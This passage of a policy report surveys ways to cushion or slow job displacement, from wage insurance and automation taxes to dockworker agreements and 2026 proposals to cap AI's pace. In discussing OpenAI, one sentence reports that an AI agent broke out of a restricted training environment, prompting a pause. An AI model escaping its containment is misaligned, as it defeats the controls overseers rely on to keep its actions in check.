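| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Lenient and strict officials | About $50,000 more over ten years, but no yearly gain by the end | About $10,000 in pay lost while training, plus public spending |
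| Wage insurance | Workers just under and just over 50 | About $18,000 more over four years | Roughly paid for itself through taxes and lower benefits |
| Year Up | Randomised trial with about 2,500 young adults | Roughly $7,000 more a year | About $28,000 per person, over half of it from employers |

In the United States, wage insurance worked mainly by getting people back into jobs sooner. It makes a lower-paid job worth taking, and people who accept one quickly avoid a long gap in employment. But a Canadian trial in the 1990s offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75 per cent of their lost pay for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks, and this hardly changed how fast they found one. The American result is promising but may not hold everywhere.

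Retraining works less well when it is open to everyone. Programmes like Year Up turn away many applicants, and most of their students are young or low-paid rather than older workers who have lost their trade. In a large federal trial of ordinary job services at 28 sites, offering funded training added little to people's earnings over two and a half years.

None of these studies measured unrest. The closest evidence is the political scientist Yotam Margalit's study of the 2004 American presidential election. George W. Bush, the sitting president, lost support where foreign competition had destroyed jobs, but lost less where the government had approved more of the affected workers for adjustment assistance. This suggests that help can reduce anger at the government. However, places where many workers qualified may also have had better organised unions or more active state officials.

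The programme was also too small to do much nationally. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that in areas hit by Chinese imports, disability payments rose about thirty times as much as adjustment assistance. Many displaced workers got money, but through a system that classified them as unfit to work. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, when Congress let its authority lapse.

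### Proposals for people displaced by AI

Legislators seldom propose compensation when they discuss AI and work, and several of the best-known plans come from AI companies.

| Proposal | Who proposed it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| "Token tax", with the money redistributed | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, May 2025 | AI companies, at perhaps 3% of revenue |
| AI Horizon Fund, partly for retraining | Senator Mark Kelly, September 2025 | AI companies |
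| "Robot tax" to benefit workers | Senator Bernie Sanders, October 2025 | Large companies that replace workers |
| Adjustment assistance for AI displacement | Anthropic, October 2025, as an idea for discussion | Left open |
| Public wealth fund with a stake for every citizen | OpenAI, April 2026 | Returns on investments, with the starting money left open |

Advocates have revived wage insurance, an older idea, as a response to AI. In 2016 President Barack Obama proposed offering it to displaced workers of any age through the unemployment insurance system, but Congress did not adopt the plan. Of all these measures, wage insurance has the best evidence that it could restore pay at low cost.

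Wage insurance would miss many of the people AI has affected most so far, because young people who have not yet been hired have no previous wage to insure. Unemployment benefit and adjustment assistance miss them too. Programmes like Year Up serve young people, but they have often trained them for entry-level office and computer support jobs, which AI now threatens. The trials of these programmes began before ChatGPT, so their results may no longer apply.

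Adjustment assistance also requires proof of what caused a job loss. Officials could check whether imports had risen in a factory's industry. They would find it much harder to tell whether a call-centre worker lost a job to a chatbot, to a colleague abroad who uses one, or to a fall in demand. Wage insurance avoids this problem if it covers all displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs.

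If AI companies earned $200 billion a year in the United States, a 3 per cent token tax would raise $6 billion. That could pay for a modest wage insurance scheme but not for a basic income. Split among some 260 million adults, it would give each about $23 a year, whereas splitting it among the 1.6 million workers that Acemoglu's forecast implies would be displaced each year would give each $3,750.

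To pay for a universal income, a public wealth fund would also have to be far larger than any that exists today. Paying every adult the $1,000 a month tested in the American trial would cost about $3.1 trillion a year. At a 4 per cent return, that would require a fund of $78 trillion, whereas Norway's, the largest in the world, holds about $2 trillion. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil money since 1982, but the payment is usually only one or two thousand dollars a year.

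A dividend has one political advantage over targeted help, which is that it would also reach workers who fear losing their jobs and graduates who have not found work. The closest evidence on a dividend's political effects comes from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina, who have paid their members a share of casino profits since the 1990s. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* found that the payments made children from poorer families more likely to vote as adults, but did not change whether their parents voted. If an AI dividend worked in the same way, its main political effect would come a generation after the job losses.

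## Can unrest be avoided by slowing a technology or bargaining over its introduction?

Compensation usually reaches people after a machine has taken their work. Governments can act earlier by banning the machine or slowing its spread, and workers can bargain over how employers introduce it.

### Rulers who tried to stop machines

In 1551–52, under Edward VI, the English Parliament banned gig mills, the same type of machine that Yorkshire's croppers were fighting 250 years later. The reason given in the law's preamble was that the mills produced bad cloth. Writers on technology often cite the ban as an attempt to prevent disorder among cloth workers. That motive is plausible, since England had two large rebellions in 1549 and cloth exports collapsed soon afterwards. The ban did not work very well. Clothiers in Gloucestershire used gig mills long before Parliament repealed the law in 1809,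 and argued that theirs were a different machine from the one in the act.

The evidence for the story about Elizabeth I is much weaker. By tradition, William Lee, a Nottinghamshire clergyman, invented the stocking frame in 1589 and showed it to the queen, who refused him a patent because it would reduce hand knitters to begging. The best-known version of her reply comes from Gravenor Henson's history of the trade, published in 1831, more than two centuries after her death. Lee did take his frames to France, which suggests that he found little support at home but doesn't explain why.

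Even if Elizabeth I did refuse William Lee a patent for his stocking frame, she did not ban the machine. A patent would have given Lee a monopoly, and in Henson's version one of her objections was that one man would control something everyone wore. Other people could still build stocking frames, and the Midlands had about 25,000 of them by 1812.

The ribbon loom, which let one person weave a dozen or more ribbons at once, provides a better example of a ban. Leiden restricted it in the 1620s after ribbon weavers protested. The Holy Roman Emperor banned it in 1685 and again in 1719, so the first ban had probably not worked. Basel, which was outside the empire, allowed the looms and became one of Europe's main centres of ribbon making.

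### The technology trap

In his 2019 book *The Technology Trap*, Carl Benedikt Frey argued that rulers before the Industrial Revolution gained little from labour-saving machines and had reason to fear the craftsmen who lost their living to them. Rulers often sided with the craftsmen, so their countries stayed poor. Britain escaped this trap when merchants and manufacturers gained influence over the government, and when competition with other states made it dangerous to fall behind. By 1769 Parliament had made it a capital crime for rioters to pull down a mill.

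According to Allen's figures for Britain, output per worker grew to 2.77 times its 1780 level by 1900, and real wages grew to 2.5 times theirs. If blocking machines in 1780 had prevented all of this growth, British workers in 1900 would have earned 60 per cent less than they did. That is an upper limit, because not all of the growth came from labour-saving machines. Most of the wage gains came after 1840, too late for many of the people whose trades the machines had destroyed.

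Frey's theory assumes that rulers could stop machines, but the gig mill and the ribbon loom suggest that they often couldn't. Inventors may also have had little interest in saving labour where labour was cheap. The historian Christine MacLeod found that fewer than one in twenty English patents between 1660 and 1799 gave saving labour as an aim. Frey's theory could explain this too, since inventors had good reason to hide an unpopular purpose. It is unclear whether bans prevented unrest. Finding out would require comparing towns that banned a machine with similar towns that allowed it.

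### How a slower pace can reduce dismissals

Some of the Yorkshire croppers would have accepted less than a ban on machines. According to E. P. Thompson, their proposals included introducing machines gradually and taxing machine-finished cloth at sixpence a yard to support men looking for work. Economists have recently made a similar case with mathematical models.

When a technology is introduced slowly, some of the job cuts can come through retirement instead of dismissal. Suppose a country has 10,000 gas-meter readers, and remote meters will eliminate 6,000 of their jobs. Each year 200 readers retire. The gas companies hire nobody new and dismiss the youngest workers first.

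| | Change takes 5 years | Change takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost each year | 1,200 | 300 |
| Retirements each year | 200 | 200 |
| Dismissals each year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total dismissals | 5,000 | 2,000 |

A slower change also prevents a queue for retraining. If the country's colleges can retrain 250 meter readers a year, they can take everyone dismissed under the slow change immediately. Under the fast one, 3,750 people would still be waiting after five years, and the last of them would wait another fifteen years. *Too fast to adjust*, a 2026 paper on AI, is about this kind of limited capacity for adjustment.

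The slow change costs money because people keep reading meters by hand when a machine could do it more cheaply. Over the twenty years, this adds up to 45,000 extra years of work. If remote metering saves $5,000 a year for each job it replaces, avoiding 3,000 dismissals costs $225 million, or $75,000 each. That is far more than the $10,000 limit on American wage insurance. But the economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that a mass layoff costs long-serving American workers well over a year's pay over their lifetimes, so the slower change could be worth the cost for them.

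### Taxes on automation

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, calculated how large a temporary tax on automation should be. In their model, competition pulls the wage for a job down to the cost of doing it by machine. If a machine can do a job for 80 coins, workers who earned 100 for it have to accept 80. A 10 per cent tax on the machine raises its cost, and therefore their pay, to 88. As workers retire or find other jobs, fewer people need this protection, and the government can lower the tax.

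In a model fitted to American clerical, sales, production and transport jobs from the mid-1980s, workers left the affected jobs at a rate of only 2.7 per cent a year, and another 2 per cent a year retired. At these rates, about 62 per cent of the original workers would still be in the same jobs after ten years and 39 per cent after twenty.

The affected workers' incomes fell by 12 per cent between 1985 and 2000 and recovered by 2025. Over a lifetime, automation left these workers the equivalent of 1 to 3 per cent worse off and everyone else about 8 per cent better off. The best tax started at roughly 7 to 16 per cent, depending on how easily workers could borrow and share risks, and then fell. In most versions, it would have left the affected workers slightly better off than if the machines had never arrived, and reduced everyone else's gain by 1 or 2 percentage points.

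These results support taxing machines but not slowing their invention. When Lehr and Restrepo assumed the technology improved half as fast, average welfare fell by 0.42 per cent. A small tax discourages firms only from buying machines that were barely cheaper than workers, so little output is lost, and the government can share out the revenue. Slower invention also delays the machines that save the most money. Lehr and Restrepo accept that paying displaced workers directly would be better than a tax if officials could identify them. The difficulty of identifying workers displaced by AI would also be a problem for adjustment assistance.

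Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that firms automate too fast even when concerns about inequality are set aside. Automation pays off over many years, but displaced workers need money straight away and often can't borrow it. Firms ignore this when they decide how quickly to automate. In their model, the best speed was about half the speed firms chose, and slowing down raised welfare by 4 per cent. Generous social insurance reduced the need for a slowdown but did not remove it.

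In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2022), Costinot and Werning studied lasting inequality between high and low earners rather than temporary losses. They put the best tax on robots at between 1 and 3.7 per cent of their value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, and the best tax on trade at close to zero. They also found that the best tax could fall as automation spread and inequality grew. The three studies disagree about the size of the tax mostly because they address different problems. A government worried about sudden job losses should pay more attention to the two that model the transition.

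*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives another argument for a tax, which is that one firm's automation can also reduce its rivals' sales. Suppose five firms sell to the same workers, and one firm's automation cuts those workers' spending by 100 coins. That firm loses only 20 coins of sales and its rivals lose the other 80, so the tax would charge it 80 coins. The argument is weaker if the firm's owners spend their extra profits, since some of that money would return to the five firms.

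### Welfare is not unrest

These models measure how well off people are on average and do not include unrest. A tax that is best on average can still leave a small group with very large losses. Lehr and Restrepo found that workers who competed with Chinese imports, 1.6 per cent of the American workforce, lost the equivalent of 9.5 to 12 per cent of their lifetime consumption. The best tax would have reduced this only to somewhat under 9 per cent. If such workers live in a few towns, as many did, they could be angry enough to protest even with that tax in place.

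The models also leave out recessions, although the worst machine breaking in England came during slumps. A tax that delays automation by a few years might move the job losses out of a recession or into one, and nobody can know which in advance.

A country that taxes its own machines may also import more goods from one that doesn't, as happened with ribbons from Basel, and its workers then lose their jobs to imports instead of machines. This matters less for work that has to be done locally, such as driving a taxi.

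A temporary tax may also become permanent. It should fall to zero as the displaced generation retires, but the people it protects have good reason to defend it. In 1961 rich countries agreed to limit cotton textile imports for one year while their own industries adjusted, and quotas of this kind lasted until the end of 2004. When Colombia opened to trade in 1990, its government planned to cut tariffs gradually, but it feared that opponents would stop the reform halfway, so it made most of the cuts within two years. Lehr and Restrepo think this was much too fast, because workers moved out of the affected jobs at about 3 per cent a year and only a rate of about 20 per cent would have justified such quick cuts.

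### Two bargains on the docks

Workers with enough power can negotiate the terms of a technology's introduction themselves. In October 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American Pacific coast, led by Harry Bridges, agreed to let employers introduce machinery with almost no restrictions. It also gave up rules that had preserved work, such as limits on the weight of each load and requirements for larger gangs than the job needed.

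In return, the employers agreed to pay about $29 million by mid-1966. They promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of machines, and guaranteed them pay for 35 hours a week if machines reduced their hours. A worker with 25 years of service could retire at 65 with $7,920, or leave at 62 and receive the same amount as $220 a month for three years.

Output per hour rose by roughly 40 per cent in the first five years, according to the economist Paul Hartman, and employers saved several times what they had paid. Trade was growing, partly because of the Vietnam War, so the guarantee of weekly pay was never needed and the bargain was never tested in a slump. In 1966 the workers shared out about $13 million that had built up to fund the guarantee. The bargain also favoured established workers, because newer ones without full registration had no guarantee.

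It is hard to say how much conflict the agreement prevented. The Pacific docks had no coast-wide strike in the 1960s, but they had not had one between 1948 and the agreement either. In 1971, as shipping containers took over, the dockworkers went on strike, partly over who would pack the containers. The strike lasted more than four months in all.

On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association opposed automation more strongly. It broke off talks in June 2024 over automated gates at the port of Mobile, Alabama. On 1 October about 45,000 dockworkers stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. They went back after three days, when employers offered a 62 per cent pay rise over six years. The two sides did not settle the dispute over automation until January 2025.

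| | Pacific coast, 1960 | Atlantic and Gulf coasts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Employers could introduce almost any | No full automation; other new equipment under agreed conditions |
| Job protection | No layoffs of fully registered workers because of machines | Extra jobs with some new equipment, such as semi-automated cranes |
| Money | $29 million fund for guarantees and retirement | Basic pay from $39 to $63 an hour by the end of the contract |
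| Length | About five and a half years | Six years, to September 2030 |

The Pacific union accepted machines in return for concessions from employers. The Atlantic union won its concessions mostly by agreeing to end a strike, and it kept the right to resist machines. The Pacific bargain was better for productivity. The later Atlantic contract protects jobs more, including those of future hires, but makes it harder to find savings that could pay for higher wages. Almost 99 per cent of the union's members who voted approved it in February 2025. Its effect on the ports will be clearer by 2030.

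Both strikes were legal stoppages rather than unrest, and the strikers had leverage without breaking machines. The dockworkers could close the ports, and their employers could not easily replace them. Most displaced workers have no such power. The handloom weavers were scattered across thousands of homes, and graduates who cannot find work have no job to strike from. Bargaining is therefore least available to the young people who seem to have lost the most from AI so far.

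### Proposals to limit the pace of AI

In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders and members of the US Congress proposed limits on how fast AI advances. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, asked AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Downes (2026) quotes their two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*: companies should observe "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each new threshold.

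Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of 10 means the next word is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

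The stated reason for the limits is safety. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives the aim as keeping humanity in control as AI becomes more capable. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The ability to monitor models has little to do with whether the labour market can absorb the people they replace, since a model that is easy to monitor could still put many accountants out of work.

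The proposal also does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one did not. Downes concluded that the proposal amounted to having no limits. But there is some evidence that OpenAI will accept delay. Constantin reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of a restricted training environment, and lost ground to competitors as a result. Altman and Brockman want shared rules because whoever slows down alone falls behind, which is also why a single country hesitates to tax robots.

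The draft SAFE AI Act would set legal limits on the pace of AI development. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI. It would let a federal centre for AI standards require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing new models. The centre could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Two rival bills go less far. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

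The bill's sponsors again give safety as their reason. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs cites threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and none of the three sponsors mentions jobs. The bill has only one Republican backer. It would let the government order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

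Limits like these would slow displacement only indirectly. Call centres can keep replacing staff with existing models, however strict the rules for new ones. Companies that proved their next models safe could release them even during a recession. By contrast, a tax on automation would slow the use of AI at work but leave companies free to build more capable models. Hashim and colleagues also mention a poll for their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. Some of those voters may be thinking of their jobs, and a safety law could disappoint them.
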